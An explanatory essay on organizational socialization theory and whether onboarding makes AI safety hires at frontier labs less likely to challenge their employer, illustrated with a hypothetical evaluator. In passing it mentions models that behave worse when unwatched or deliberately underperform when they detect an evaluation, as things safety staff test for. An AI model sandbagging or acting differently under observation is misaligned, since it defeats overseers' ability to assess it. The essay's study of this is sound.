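# How organizations break in newcomers, and whether onboarding makes AI safety hires less likely to challenge their lab

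## Why the first months in a job matter, and why they matter for AI safety hires

Organizational socialization is the process by which a newcomer learns the skills, norms and knowledge needed to fill a role in an organization. Employers plan part of it, such as an induction week, a training course or a mentor, and usually call that part onboarding. The rest happens informally, as colleagues show the newcomer, mostly without meaning to, what people there take seriously. Scholars have studied the process for more than sixty years. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) identified 256 quantitative studies that met its criteria for a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results. Employers care about the subject largely because newcomers leave. Bauer and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a third of new hires were gone within a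 year even before the pandemic.

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a further reason to care about a newcomer's first months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all recruit people, here called safety hires, to study or reduce the risks of the systems they build. One safety hire might test whether a new model will help an amateur make a pathogen, while another might look for signs that a model behaves worse when nobody is checking. Part of their job is to tell the company what it is doing wrong, but they learn how things are done from colleagues at the same company, many of whom built the systems they are assessing. If early experience shapes what people are later willing to dispute, a lab could recruit someone to criticize its work and unintentionally make that person less willing to do so.

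An ordinary workplace makes the vocabulary easier to understand. Suppose a pharmacist is a newcomer on a hospital ward. Her role is what other people expect of whoever holds her post, such as checking prescriptions and querying doses that look wrong. The senior pharmacist shows her the software, and a nurse tells her which consultant hates phone calls before ten. Both are socialization agents, the people from whom a newcomer learns the role. Within a few months she will have settled into a stance toward the job, called her role orientation. She may run the checks exactly as her predecessor did, add one, or decide that a ward pharmacist should be arguing about what the doctors prescribe in the first place. The hospital pays her partly to object, as a lab pays a safety hire, and the nurse's tip taught her one situation in which to hold back.

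Much of the later work on socialization starts from a theory that Van Maanen and Schein, two scholars at MIT, circulated as a working paper, *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (1977), and published two years later. The published version, as quoted in Coghlan's *Edgar H. Schein* (2024), describes socialization as learning the ropes of a role, including which "behaviors and perspectives are customary and desirable". Perspectives matter here because a newcomer who adopts them may stop noticing that there is anything the organization could be wrong about, whereas one who learns only the behaviors can still think it is mistaken.

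### How newcomers come under influence

The standard explanation for why the early months matter so much is uncertainty reduction theory, which Bauer and colleagues describe as dominant in the field when the previous comprehensive meta-analysis appeared in 2007. The theory holds that newcomers are anxious because they do not yet know what their tasks require, what other people expect, who their colleagues are or what sort of organization they have joined. To reduce that anxiety, they look for cues by asking, watching and copying, and they rely on whatever structure the employer provides.

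Whoever supplies the cues then gains influence, and this step matters most for a safety hire. A person who does not yet know what a good answer looks like cannot easily discount a poor one. The pharmacist cannot tell whether the nurse's remark about the consultant reflects ward policy, long experience or a private grudge, and by the time she can, she has been acting on it for months.

Uncertainty reduction accounts fairly well for role clarity, the newcomer's sense of what the job is. But critics in the field have pointed out that giving people information does not explain why colleagues accept them, why they grow confident or why they feel that they fit. Researchers have therefore added other accounts. On the resource-based view, newcomers cope with a stressful change by drawing on support, feedback and their own traits, and those who start with more of these resources gain others more easily.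 On the interactionist view, newcomers work out what events mean, and who they are in the new setting, through repeated dealings with insiders. The three accounts differ over whether the newcomer lacks information, support or meaning, but in all of them newcomers depend on insiders for much of what they lack.

The evidence for the step from cue to influence is weaker than the size of the literature suggests. Bauer and colleagues say that their analysis does not examine the interactions between newcomers and insiders as such. They judge early adjustment by social acceptance, role clarity, task mastery and perceived fit, and later success by job satisfaction, commitment, intention to leave, performance and well-being. Their model does not include willingness to tell the organization that it is wrong, so a safety hire could do well on every measure whether they criticize the lab well or not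 at all.

Newcomers can take cues from how a group reacts to events as well as from advice. Schein (1990), in *Organisational culture*, gives the example of a group in which one member attacks the leader. The leader hits back, the others concur or say nothing, and the offender apologizes for the mistake. The group has begun to form a norm against attacking the leader. If the pattern recurs, the norm becomes a belief and eventually an assumption, which people no longer question and become less and less willing to discuss. If the leader and the group respond differently, a different norm forms. Schein drew the example from research on training groups, where everybody is new at once. A newcomer who saw the same exchange in the second week of a job would presumably learn the same lesson, and probably faster, having so little else to go on.

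Schein came to these questions through his work with former prisoners of war. In 1953 the US Army sent him, then a young psychologist, to Korea to help assess American soldiers returning from Chinese captivity. His ship was three weeks late, and he spent the wait asking the men what had happened to them. Coghlan recounts that the captors had controlled news from outside, undermined rank and friendship, and housed prisoners with cellmates who had already secretly confessed and now acted as friendly persuaders. Schein called the method coercive persuasion. After he joined MIT in 1956, he looked for milder forms of it in American business and thought he found them at firms such as IBM and General Electric, which took recruits to isolated retreat centers for intensive training in company values.

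The comparison goes too far in that employees can resign, though Schein replied that many can do so only in theory. *5 enduring management ideas from MIT Sloan's Edgar Schein* quotes an interview in which he extended the argument from prisoners to people in "golden handcuffs", whose money or tenure ties them to an institution. He said such people gain nothing by dissenting and will "sooner or later be influenced". If he is right, the strength of socialization depends partly on how much an employee would lose by leaving, which varies from person to person. That would matter for any safety hire whose pay depends heavily on staying.

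Schein also had more modest data from peacetime. *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management* (1968) described surveys at MIT's management school. Senior executives on the school's courses consistently opposed government intervention in business, the faculty favored it, and master's students stood roughly in the middle. During their time at the school, students moved away from business attitudes and toward the faculty's. This could be because the people who supply the cues gain influence, or because the faculty had some good arguments. The same ambiguity applies to any safety hire who arrives worried about a lab's plans and is less worried six months later. Colleagues may have worn the worry down, or the newcomer may have seen evidence that outsiders lack and been right to change position, and the change of attitude alone doesn't show which happened.

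### Conformity, rebellion and the ground between

Newcomers respond to this pressure in different ways, which Schein sorted into three types. Conformists, at one extreme, accept all of the organization's norms and learn all of its assumptions. In the 1990 article, Schein called this a custodial orientation. Applied to a single role, the term means accepting the role's purpose and methods as inherited. Rebels, at the other extreme, reject everything. They usually leave, and Schein expected those who could not leave to turn to subversion and sabotage.

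Between the two he placed creative individualism. A creative individualist accepts every pivotal norm, meaning those a member must accept to remain a member, and rejects the peripheral ones, about which the organization can survive a good deal of disagreement. This leaves room for new ideas about both the work and how the organization does it. For example, a hospital pharmacist has to accept the importance of patient safety to keep the job, but can ignore the custom of not phoning before ten.

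Brown and Harvey (2006), in *Individual in Organization or Society*, call creative individualism the ideal for a healthy organization and warn that full conformity can bring stagnation. They also note that newcomers often cannot tell which norms are pivotal, that norms change, and that a norm that is pivotal in one department may be peripheral or absent in the next. A cautious newcomer will probably treat too many norms as pivotal, because the penalty for breaking a pivotal norm is much worse than the penalty for following a peripheral one unnecessarily.

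Schein's scheme has a deeper problem when applied to safety hires, because it has no place for someone who accepts nearly everything about a lab but rejects one pivotal assumption. That person is hardly a rebel, and may be the most useful safety hire of all. One such assumption is that a lab should keep training more capable models because it is better for careful people to do it. In a company founded on that belief, it is about as pivotal as a norm can be, but a conscientious safety researcher might one day conclude that it is false. Creative individualism leaves little room for strategy challenge, which means questioning what the whole organization is trying to do rather than what one's own job is. A creative individualist may devise a better test for dangerous capabilities and rewrite the procedure for running it without questioning whether the company should have built the model.

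It also matters what the newcomer is conforming to. Schein compared two real companies under invented names. Staff at the "Action Company", a fast-growing technology manufacturer, assumed that truth comes out of argument, and that people must do the right thing even if that means disobeying the boss. Staff at the "Multi Company", an old European chemical firm, assumed that truth comes from senior, wiser people, and went along with those people's decisions once they were made. A newcomer who conformed fully at the Action Company would therefore argue with colleagues. Schein's own start at MIT was somewhat similar. He asked his senior colleague Douglas McGregor for a predecessor's notes on the course he was to teach, and McGregor told him to design his own. According to Coghlan, Schein later joked that this had socialized him so well that nobody could get him to coordinate anything with anyone.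 So a lab whose staff expect loud disagreement might produce outspoken safety hires through ordinary socialization. It is less clear whether those hires would also challenge the lab's basic assumptions. The Action Company's staff argued about nearly everything, but Schein does not describe them questioning their assumption that argument leads to truth.

### What a lab should want

A frontier lab still has excellent reasons to want custodial behavior from everyone, including safety staff, in large parts of the job. Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that amount to the model itself, are valuable to thieves, so a newcomer who improvises about where to store them is dangerous. Rules about who may see the results of tests for weapons-related capabilities also need strict compliance. Schein warned in 1968 that nonconformity and overconformity each carry dangers, and a lab faces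 both in the same person. It needs someone who will follow the access rules to the letter and will also say when a launch should not go ahead. The worry is that training people to follow rules makes them less likely to object to a launch.

Recruitment also makes the effect of onboarding harder to judge. Schein observed that organizations tend to look for new members who already hold the "right" assumptions, and that such people need less formal socialization. If a lab hired only researchers who were comfortable with its strategy, few of them would challenge it however the lab ran its onboarding, and an observer could easily mistake the effect of hiring for an effect of onboarding.

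Schein based his ideas on prisoners of war, management students and large industrial firms, so applying them to AI companies is an argument by analogy. How far the analogy holds depends on three questions. The first is whether onboarding shapes role orientation or people mostly keep the orientation they brought with them. Ashforth and Saks offer some evidence that onboarding matters. In *Socialization tactics*, they found that business graduates who went through more structured onboarding reported less innovation in their roles. The second question is which pattern of onboarding the frontier labs use, since findings about structured programs are weak evidence about a company with little formal onboarding. The third concerns embedded safety researchers, who do their safety work inside the teams that build models or products. Their closest socialization agents are the colleagues whose work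 they may need to oppose, and this closeness might make them less likely to challenge the lab's strategy, or merely better informed when they do.

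## The six choices an organization makes when it brings people in

Van Maanen and Schein describe six pairs of opposing socialization tactics, which are ways to structure a newcomer's early experience. An organization can train newcomers together or one at a time, away from the regular staff or among them, through known steps or in no set order, and with or without a timetable. It can give them an experienced person to copy or no one, and it can affirm who they already are or try to change them. For most tactics, the theory predicts whether newcomers will tend to accept the role as inherited or change it.

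An organization may choose its practices deliberately or fall into them because they suit the people who dominate it, according to Epstein (1983), *Socialization practices and their consequences*, which applied the theory to engineers at a fast-growing computer firm. Few employers are fully at one end of every pair. For example, QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a summary from an American center on the child-welfare workforce, treats training in groups as a matter of degree.

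The theory also separates two ways of changing a role. Content innovation keeps the role's purpose but changes the knowledge or methods used, as when a ward pharmacist adds a check. Role innovation rejects or redefines the purpose, as when the pharmacist decides that her job is to dispute what the doctors prescribe. Epstein merges the two into one "innovative" outcome when she goes through the pairs of tactics, which is enough to show whether each tactic encourages or discourages innovation.

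### Together or alone, apart from the staff or among them

Collective socialization puts a group of newcomers through the same experiences together, as a police academy does with a class of recruits. Individual socialization brings them in one at a time, through experiences that are more or less their own, as when an apprentice joins a cabinetmaker. A recorded course that fifty new hires each watch alone at home is harder to classify. It probably counts as individual socialization, because the theory's reasoning depends on what newcomers work out with one another, and these new hires don't discuss the course.

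Under the theory, collective socialization should produce custodians. Newcomers trained together soon agree on what their situation is and how to behave in it, and that agreement constrains anyone who wants to act differently. But Epstein also reports that a group kept apart from existing staff may develop its own solidarity and resist the organization more. Perhaps collective training mainly makes newcomers alike, usually in accepting what they are told but sometimes in resisting it. Ten safety hires who started in the same week and were all troubled by the same launch decision would be harder to persuade than one.

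Formal socialization separates newcomers from regular members and puts them through experiences designed for newcomers, while informal socialization has them learn the job by doing it among the regulars. Epstein says formal training prepares a person for a new status and informal training for a new role. A cadet at a military academy learns how an officer ought to think and what an officer may not do, whereas a cook who starts on a busy Friday night learns to get plates out. Van Maanen and Schein, as quoted by Epstein, call formal training "most likely to produce custodial" outcomes because it emphasizes proper attitudes and gives clear prescriptions.

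Collective and formal socialization can each occur without the other, though people easily confuse them because academies are both. A lone recruit who spends a week with an instructor in a training room gets formal, individual socialization. Six trainees who start on a factory floor on the same morning, work beside the regular crew and trade complaints at lunch get collective, informal socialization. To code a case as collective or individual, one asks who else is learning, and to code it as formal or informal, one asks whether the newcomer is learning apart from the people who already do the job.

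The second question is harder to answer when newcomers have mentors, because a mentor can have an official title even where the training is informal. Some newcomers at the computer firm had an "official mentor", but Epstein classed the firm's approach as informal. That was sensible, because the newcomers did real engineering among other engineers from the start and learned most things on their own.

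### Steps and dates

In sequential socialization, a newcomer passes through distinct, known stages on the way to a target role. In random socialization, the stages are unknown, ambiguous or changeable, and insiders may not agree on what the target role is. Doctors train sequentially, from medical school through supervised practice to a specialty. The path to general manager is often random, since one manager came up through sales, another through finance, and neither could tell a newcomer what to do next. Compulsory modules that people may take in any order fall in between, because the newcomer knows what remains to be done but no module builds on the one before.

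An organization that uses fixed socialization tells newcomers how long the transition to their next role will take, while one that uses variable socialization doesn't. A six-month probation with a known end date is fixed. Some employers state only the minimum time before promotion, which Epstein classifies as variable because newcomers still can't tell when they will be promoted.

Whether a process is sequential is separate from whether it is fixed. A doctorate is sequential and variable because the student knows the stages (courses, examinations, thesis, defense) but often doesn't know when the last one will end. A two-year trainee scheme that sends people wherever there is a gap, then gives them a permanent post on a stated day, is random and fixed.

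The difference matters because, in the theory, the two kinds of structure have opposite effects. Known stages favor a custodial orientation because newcomers have to satisfy the people who control entry to the next stage, and conforming is the obvious way to do that. Without clear stages, newcomers have no one to conform to and can attend to the work, so the theory predicts more innovation from them.

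A known timetable, by contrast, favors innovation. Newcomers who can't tell when or whether the next move will come are anxious and rely on rumor and precedent, which favors conformity. Whoever can promote them or hold them back becomes powerful, and agreeing with that person is a way to relieve the anxiety. When the timetable is fixed, colleagues regard anyone who falls behind it as a failure and may isolate them. The theory does not specify how such people turn out.

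Epstein's case contradicted the prediction about timetables. The engineering group had no fixed ones, but she still judged it innovative. This was the only one of the seven links between tactics and outcomes she tested (the six pairs and one more from a related list) that failed. Her explanation is that a high-growth, high-technology organization can do without fixed timetables and not produce the anxiety the theory predicts. The firm had grown by more than 20% a year for six years. Such growth presumably creates enough openings that no single manager can block an engineer for long, though the study did not test this. The exception is relevant to applying the theory to frontier labs, which have also been growing fast.

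Epstein also proposed one mechanism for all the pairs. She argued that moderate anxiety allows innovation, while too little or too much prevents it, drawing on research on scientists which suggested that people create best with some uncertainty and a fairly high level of security. This would explain why both a very clear program and a very bewildering one might fail to produce new ideas. But it fits fixed timetables badly. By her own account, they leave newcomers with little anxiety, which should lead to conformity, yet the theory predicts innovation.

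### Predecessors and prior selves

In serial socialization, experienced members groom newcomers for the same kind of job, as when a new nurse shadows another nurse for a month. In disjunctive socialization, the newcomer has nobody to follow, because the post is new, its previous holders have gone, or the organization wants a break with how they did things. A company's first data-protection officer is an example. Schein's start at MIT lies between the two, since he had a predecessor but McGregor kept him from following them.

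A newcomer with a role model can see their likely future in someone a few years ahead, and the easiest course is to follow. Serial socialization should therefore favor a custodial orientation and keep an organization stable, at some risk of stagnation. How closely newcomers follow depends a good deal on the mentor. Newcomers without a role model may flounder, but they are freer to find a new way of working because nobody has shown them the old one.

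The last pair concerns the identity a newcomer arrives with. Investiture confirms that identity and treats the newcomer's existing traits and skills as useful. Divestiture denies or strips away part of it and puts the organization's identity in its place. A firm practices investiture when it hires a well-known designer, gives her a studio and asks for more of the same work. The standard example of divestiture is military basic training, where recruits have their hair cropped and are no longer called by their first names.

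According to Epstein, investiture often includes a honeymoon period in which nobody makes unreasonable demands and colleagues tolerate odd habits. This lets newcomers try their own ideas, so the theory predicts innovation. Divestiture uproots people and leaves them anxious, which pushes them toward a custodial orientation. It also builds strong ties among those who go through it together. Epstein notes that almost any new job involves some divestiture, because the work changes and the person has left something behind.

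Many employers use investiture and divestiture at once. A lab might hire an academic for her expertise in finding flaws in models, praise that expertise in front of the team, and require her to stop publishing what she finds. A single scale from investiture to divestiture would place her in the middle, as if she had experienced little of either. Kuang (2023), in *From Outsiders to Insiders*, redefines them as separate tactics, which fits the academic's case better because she can score high on both.

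The effect of investiture also depends on whom an organization hires, because it can affirm only the traits newcomers bring. Epstein's supervisors looked for individualistic, creative people, so affirming them kept the place inventive. An employer that recruited cautious people and affirmed them just as warmly would probably keep them cautious.

### When the result depends on the teacher

In the theory, newcomers who are left to learn among colleagues, without a cohort or a course, do not necessarily think more independently. Individual and informal socialization have no fixed effect because the result depends on who the socialization agents are.

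A formal course is designed in advance, and the instructor's own opinions get into it only so far. In informal socialization, the newcomer learns on the job from whoever is near, and picks up that person's shortcuts and loyalties along with the technique. The newcomer will probably experiment if that colleague does, and may never start asking questions if the colleague has stopped. Informal socialization therefore has the "potential for more extreme responses", a phrase Epstein quotes from the original.

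Individual socialization works in much the same way. A newcomer trained alone has no fellow recruits to compare impressions with, so the trainer's account goes mostly unchallenged. Separate training still produces similar people unless the trainers themselves differ. If a lab placed ten safety hires with ten engineers who already shared a view of the company, all ten hires could come to share it too.

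Epstein's engineering group fits this account. She interviewed thirteen supervisors, and all twelve who discussed the working climate described it as unstructured and sink-or-swim. Eleven said guidance and training came individually. Ten said newcomers learned about job levels and careers "by osmosis" or by asking. Both tactics could have either encouraged or discouraged innovation. She predicted they would encourage it because the organization, and therefore its supervisors, already favored it.

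This is a weak test. Epstein relied on a company document and an outside observer's assessment to establish that the group was innovative, and she never measured whether particular newcomers changed their jobs. Her interviews record what supervisors said they did with newcomers. The newcomers might have described it differently, although an earlier, limited set of their accounts showed many similarities. A prediction that depends on the agents is also hard to refute unless somebody measures the agents first, because whether informal onboarding produces innovators or conformists, the result can be attributed to how innovative their colleagues were.

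Even so, the claim is plausible, and it matters for the question about safety hires. Even if we knew a lab had little formal onboarding, we couldn't predict from that alone whether its newcomers would challenge it. We would also need to know who sits next to them, what that person thinks a safety researcher is for, and whether the newcomers have anyone else to ask.

### Combinations, and a seventh pair

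Because an organization uses all the tactics at once, Van Maanen and Schein also name the combinations most likely to produce each orientation. Socialization is most likely to produce a custodial orientation when it is sequential, variable, serial and based on divestiture. It is most likely to produce content innovation when it is collective, formal, random, fixed and disjunctive, and role innovation when it is individual, informal, random, disjunctive and based on investiture.

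The lists sometimes differ from what the separate predictions would suggest. Collective and formal socialization each tend to produce a custodial orientation on their own, yet both are on the list for content innovation. This may be because content innovation leaves the purpose of the role unchanged. Recruits taught as a class away from the workplace may learn newer methods than the incumbents use and still agree with one another and their instructors about what the job is for. The list for a custodial orientation doesn't specify whether socialization is collective or formal, so an organization could presumably produce custodians through either a training school or apprenticeships.

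The recipe for role innovation also includes individual and informal socialization, the two tactics whose results depend on the agents. They probably belong there because the recipe is also disjunctive. A newcomer who learns alone, on the job, with no predecessor to copy, has no strong agent whose outlook could decide the result. If socialization is serial instead, the same newcomer depends heavily on one experienced person. This reading goes a little beyond what the theory states, but it implies that individual and informal socialization are most sensitive to the agent when socialization is also serial.

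In a related 1978 article, Van Maanen had listed a seventh pair, tournament or contest, which describes how an organization treats success and failure over a career. In a tournament, the organization sorts people early into winners and losers, and the losers can't recover. For example, a firm might never promote anyone who failed a first assessment. In a contest, people with similar records get a similar chance at each new post, whatever happened in the last round. Many workplaces are hard to classify because they officially run contests, but managers quietly take past failures into account.

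According to the theory, tournaments should discourage innovation because trying something new can fail, and one failure may be enough to end a person's prospects. Contests should encourage it because they reward performance and leave room to recover from failure. This choice differs from the one between fixed and variable timetables, which concerns when the next move comes, not whether a mistake can rule it out for good. The choice between tournaments and contests covers more than onboarding, but a newcomer can learn within weeks which one the organization uses by noticing what happened to the last person who made a mistake.

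### Coding one evaluator's first months

To illustrate the theory, suppose a frontier lab hires Marta, a security engineer, as an evaluator to test whether new models can help an attacker break into computer networks. Before joining, she published a sharp criticism of the lab's earlier tests.

Marta is the only person to join the evaluation team that month. After a short company induction, she starts work on a live evaluation, sitting among the people who run it. She helps with whatever is urgent, and no one can describe the steps to leading an evaluation. Her manager says it will happen "when you're ready". Daniel, who has done the same job for three years, goes over her plans and takes her to his meetings. The manager often tells colleagues that the team hired Marta for her criticism and wants more of it.

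Her move into the evaluator's role is therefore individual, informal, random, variable and serial, and it uses investiture. The table shows this coding next to the three combinations.

| Pair | Favors a custodial orientation | Favors content innovation | Favors role innovation | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Not specified | Collective | Individual | Individual |
| Formal or informal | Not specified | Formal | Informal | Informal |
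| Sequential or random | Sequential | Random | Random | Random |
| Fixed or variable | Variable | Fixed | Not specified | Variable |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial | Disjunctive | Disjunctive | Serial |
| Investiture or divestiture | Divestiture | Not specified | Investiture | Investiture |

Marta matches four of the five conditions for role innovation, two of the four for a custodial orientation and one of the five for content innovation. If every pair mattered equally, we could predict that she will redefine what an evaluator is for, but the theory doesn't specify how much each pair matters.

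It is better to consider how each pair affects Marta. Investiture and the lack of set stages push her toward innovation. The open-ended wait to lead an evaluation pushes the other way, because it gives her manager power over her and makes agreement safer. Daniel's presence, a form of serial socialization, also pushes her toward a custodial orientation. Because she learns alone and on the job, the effect of the individual and informal tactics depends on his outlook. If he runs the tests well, sends the results to his superiors and regards a launch as someone else's decision, the theory suggests she will become a capable custodian. If he has argued against launches and thinks arguing is part of the job, she will probably do the same.

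The second outcome is hard to label because Marta would be challenging the company, but she would also be copying Daniel, who had the job before her, and custodians copy their predecessors.

Small changes to the arrangement would alter the prediction. If the lab promised her an evaluation of her own to run in month six, regardless of what anyone thought of her opinions, her passage would become fixed, and the theory would predict that she would take more risks. If she learned that the last evaluator to delay a launch had never led another project, she would have reason to think she was in a tournament, and the manager's praise for her criticism might have little effect.

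Marta is going through two passages, one into the company and one into the evaluator's role. The theory applies to each passage separately, so the company induction needs its own coding. Suppose the induction lasts three days, puts forty starters in a room away from their teams, and takes them through modules on passwords, data handling and access to test results in a set order. That induction is collective, formal, sequential and fixed. Three of those four choices lean custodial, which suits rules of this kind. The theory doesn't require an employer to use the same methods to teach people how to judge whether a model is safe.

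The prediction about fixed and variable timetables, one of the six, failed in Epstein's study, which is a problem for anyone coding a real workplace. Jones also disputed it in 1986, along with the prediction about investiture. Without those two pairs, Marta's coding has one choice that pushes toward innovation, one that pushes toward a custodial orientation, and much that depends on Daniel.

### How people learn and what they learn

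The most serious objection to the scheme is that it describes how an organization teaches people but not what it teaches them. A lab could run a two-day course on why its strategy is right, or one on launches it had handled badly and the employees who had objected. Both could be collective, formal, sequential and fixed, with experienced staff as instructors, so the six pairs would give the same prediction for both. That seems wrong, because an employer who wanted newcomers to challenge decisions would care far more about which course it ran than about whether they took it in a group.

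Some evidence suggests that content matters in its own right. *OD Interventions that Enhance Equal Opportunity* (Jordan, 1983), a thesis by a US Navy officer, describes a study of appointments to West Point, the Army's academy. Candidates who received a booklet that realistically described life there were more likely to accept a place and to last the first year than those who received no booklet. Research on telephone operators likewise found that realistic job previews led to greater satisfaction and longer stays. This research concerned people who had not yet started, and it did not measure dissent. In each case, though, the employer changed what newcomers knew without necessarily changing any of the six tactics.

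Defenders of the theory can reply that the method is part of the lesson. Jordan argues that what people learn about a work role is often a direct result of how they learn it. He found two approaches to equal opportunity in the Navy. One made it a special interest of the service's most senior officer, with an elaborate reporting system and specialist advisers. Commands faced sanctions for doing badly and got no reward for doing well. He observes that people often saw this approach as punitive, a message at odds with the program's aim of promoting fair treatment. This is one officer's judgment, not an experiment, but most people who have sat through compulsory training will recognize the effect. A lab that told newcomers to speak up, in a room where nobody could interrupt the speaker, would also be teaching them to stay quiet.

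The reply shows that method can convey a message, but not that method alone can predict what newcomers will come to believe. For some of the pairs, the theory itself partly implies this limit. In the theory, the outcome of individual and informal socialization depends on the agents, and one of the main ways agents differ is in what they teach. Serial socialization has the same gap, since a predecessor passes on a particular way of doing the job, which might include raising objections.

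Anyone coding a lab's onboarding would therefore do well to also describe what newcomers hear and see about disagreement. That description affects how to interpret "custodial". If Daniel teaches Marta that an evaluator with serious doubts about a model must object to its launch, and she accepts the role exactly as he teaches it, her orientation is custodial and she will object when she has such doubts.

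## Accepting a role, improving it or redefining it

Whether Marta's objections would make her a custodian or an innovator depends on what accepting a role involves. Schein had studied that question in the professions before he and Van Maanen wrote about tactics. *Occupational Socialization in the Professions* (Schein, 1970) describes a career marked by "total acceptance" of a profession's current norms. The practitioner also accepts the profession's current knowledge and skill, and is content to use them in a traditionally defined role. He works hard to maintain the norms, goes along with whatever licensing exists, and favors strong professional associations run mainly by elected colleagues.

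This dentist is diligent and public-spirited, and most people would be glad to have him. He accepts both what his profession knows and what it thinks its members are for, which roughly makes him a custodian in Van Maanen and Schein's theory. A content innovator accepts the profession's purpose but not its knowledge. A role innovator disputes the purpose, sometimes while using entirely conventional skills. For example, a tax lawyer could start defending tenants against eviction without inventing any law.

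Medical writers adopted these terms within a few years. *Behavioral science in family practice* (1977) called for a critical review of the custodial aspects of the physician's role and for more role innovation, so that family medicine would turn toward the social problems of the day. In this scheme, a doctor who adopts a better inhaler for asthma is a content innovator, while one who decides that a patient's damp apartment is also a medical responsibility has begun to redefine the role.

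### One evaluator, three orientations

Suppose Daniel leaves the lab and Marta takes over his evaluation suite, the set of tests he ran on every new model. The suite gives the model a practice network to break into and records how far it gets. Marta reports the results to the executives who decide whether to launch the model.

If she is a custodian, she runs the tests as Daniel did, checks the records for errors, delivers the report on time and leaves the decision to launch to the executives. None of this is easy, and doing it badly could be dangerous.

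After a few months she might notice that the suite gives the model only basic hacking tools, while a real attacker would give it good ones, so the scores understate the danger. She builds a harder suite with better tools. This is content innovation because the purpose is still to tell the executives what the model can do before they decide, even if the work takes half a year, annoys her colleagues and delays a launch.

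She becomes a role innovator if she disputes what the tests are for or who may act on the results. She might argue that an evaluator who finds a serious problem should be able to stop the launch until the company fixes it, which would turn her from an adviser into a decision-maker. Or she might argue that the results belong to the hospitals and power companies whose networks an attacker would target, which would change whom she works for.

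Whether a change counts as content or role innovation depends on how people state the job's purpose. Suppose Marta starts testing whether models deliberately do worse when they detect an evaluation. This is a new method if her job is to find out whether a model is dangerous, but closer to a new purpose if her job is to supply a number for the launch document. The best guide is probably what her colleagues would expect of anyone in her post, since those expectations make up the role. The same act can therefore get different labels at different companies, and an evaluator who uses a veto is a custodian at a lab where evaluators already have one.

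The three orientations also aren't ranked by usefulness. An evaluator with a harder test suite might find a danger that arguing about vetoes would not have revealed, and an evaluator with a veto but a bad suite would stop the wrong launches.

Applying the scheme to companies rather than professions also changes what a custodian looks after. A hospital pharmacist who refuses to dispense a dangerous dose, even if the consultant insists, defies someone powerful at work but upholds the norms of her profession, and she can point to a license and a professional body. AI evaluators have no comparable license, and their field is young enough that many of its norms come from the companies that employ them. A safety hire therefore has fewer loyalties outside the lab, so a custodial orientation toward the job is more likely to mean deferring to the lab.

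### Disputing where the company is going

Now suppose Marta concludes that the company should stop training more capable models until networks can withstand the ones it already has. This is a strategy challenge, because she is disputing what the company as a whole is trying to do rather than an evaluator's job.

The three orientations describe a new hire's stance toward her own role. Challenging the lab's strategy is separate from these, rather than a fourth step slightly more radical than role innovation, so she can combine it with any of them.

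| Stance toward the role | Accepts the company's direction | Disputes the company's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Custodial | Runs Daniel's suite and reports the scores | Does the same, and tells the chief executive that the company should not build the next model |
| Content innovation | Builds a harder suite so that the company can launch with more confidence | Builds a harder suite and cites its results as a reason to stop |
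| Role innovation | Wins evaluators a veto because she wants the company to stay careful while it stays ahead | Says evaluators should answer to the public because the company is on the wrong course |

The bottom-left and top-right cells matter most. At the bottom left, Marta has transformed her job, and this may strengthen the company's strategy, since executives can now tell customers and regulators that somebody independent-minded has the power to say no. She could be the most innovative newcomer the lab has hired without ever asking whether it should be in the race. At the top right, a survey of her working habits would show a conventional employee. Her view of the company is unrelated to how she runs the tests, and colleagues may take that view more seriously because she runs them so reliably.

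The two kinds of challenge nevertheless seem to occur together in some people. A person who asks why the lab tests models before a launch is close to asking why it launches them, and someone who feels entitled to rewrite her own job probably feels entitled to an opinion about the chief executive's. But winning changes to a role can also discourage someone from criticizing the company. Once Marta has won her veto, she holds an important post that she would put at risk by condemning the company's course, and she can tell herself that her presence makes that course safer.

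Research on role innovation does not settle which pull is stronger, because it relies on people's reports of what they have done with their own jobs. If structured onboarding makes newcomers less likely to change their roles, it might also make them less likely to question the strategy, but somebody would have to measure that separately. Even if Marta doubts the strategy, she may not say so, since people can hold an opinion for years without offering it as a suggestion (promotive voice) or a warning (prohibitive voice).

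Schein's advice left little room for redefining a role. In an afterword to a republication of *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, he noted that some experts now wanted corporate cultures to encourage diversity while others wanted loyalty. He recommended accepting the existing culture and making the best of it. That is sensible advice for someone who wants a better evaluation suite, but someone who thinks the culture rests on a mistaken bet would have to drop the challenge to follow it.

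### Changing the job and being changed by it

The three orientations describe what happens to the role but not what happens to the newcomer. In 1984, the British psychologist Nigel Nicholson covered both in a theory of work-role transitions, meaning any move into a new job or large change in an existing one. People can adjust by changing themselves, including their skills, values and view of the world, or by changing the role, including its tasks, methods and goals. Nicholson treated these as two separate axes, so a person can do a lot of either, both or neither, which gives four modes of adjustment.

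The theory's main predictions concern discretion and novelty. Discretion is how much freedom the job gives its holder to decide what to do and how. A newcomer with little discretion cannot change the role much, even if they want to. Novelty is how far the job's demands differ from what the person has done before. A newcomer has little need to change unless they lack the skills for the job and have to learn them.

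| Mode | Personal change | Role change | Predicted when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Low | Low | Low discretion, low novelty | An evaluator changes labs and runs much the same tests under strict procedures |
| Absorption | High | Low | Low discretion, high novelty | A biologist learns to test models by following a fixed protocol |
| Determination | Low | High | High discretion, low novelty | A security engineer gets a free hand and rebuilds the job around methods she already knows |
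| Exploration | High | High | High discretion, high novelty | An academic gets an open brief in an unfamiliar field and changes both the tests and her idea of a good test |

Motive, prior socialization and induction can also move people between modes. People who want control should tend to change the role, while people who want feedback should tend to change themselves, because they keep asking others how they are doing and act on the answers. Prior socialization means the habits and expectations people bring from earlier jobs. For induction, Nicholson drew on the tactics of Van Maanen and Schein. Divestiture should increase personal change, since that is its aim, and having no predecessor to copy should leave newcomers more room to change the role.

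The second axis is the more useful one for the question about safety hires. Replication and absorption both look custodial from outside because the job doesn't change. But the evaluator who changed labs still has her old opinions, while the biologist may have adopted much of the lab's outlook along with its protocol. Exploration is even easier to misread. The academic with the open brief produces new tests every month, so anyone counting innovations would call her independent. But she is learning an unfamiliar field from people who believe in the company's strategy, and even as she changes her role she may lose her doubts about that strategy, for good reasons or bad ones.

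### How well the predictions hold up

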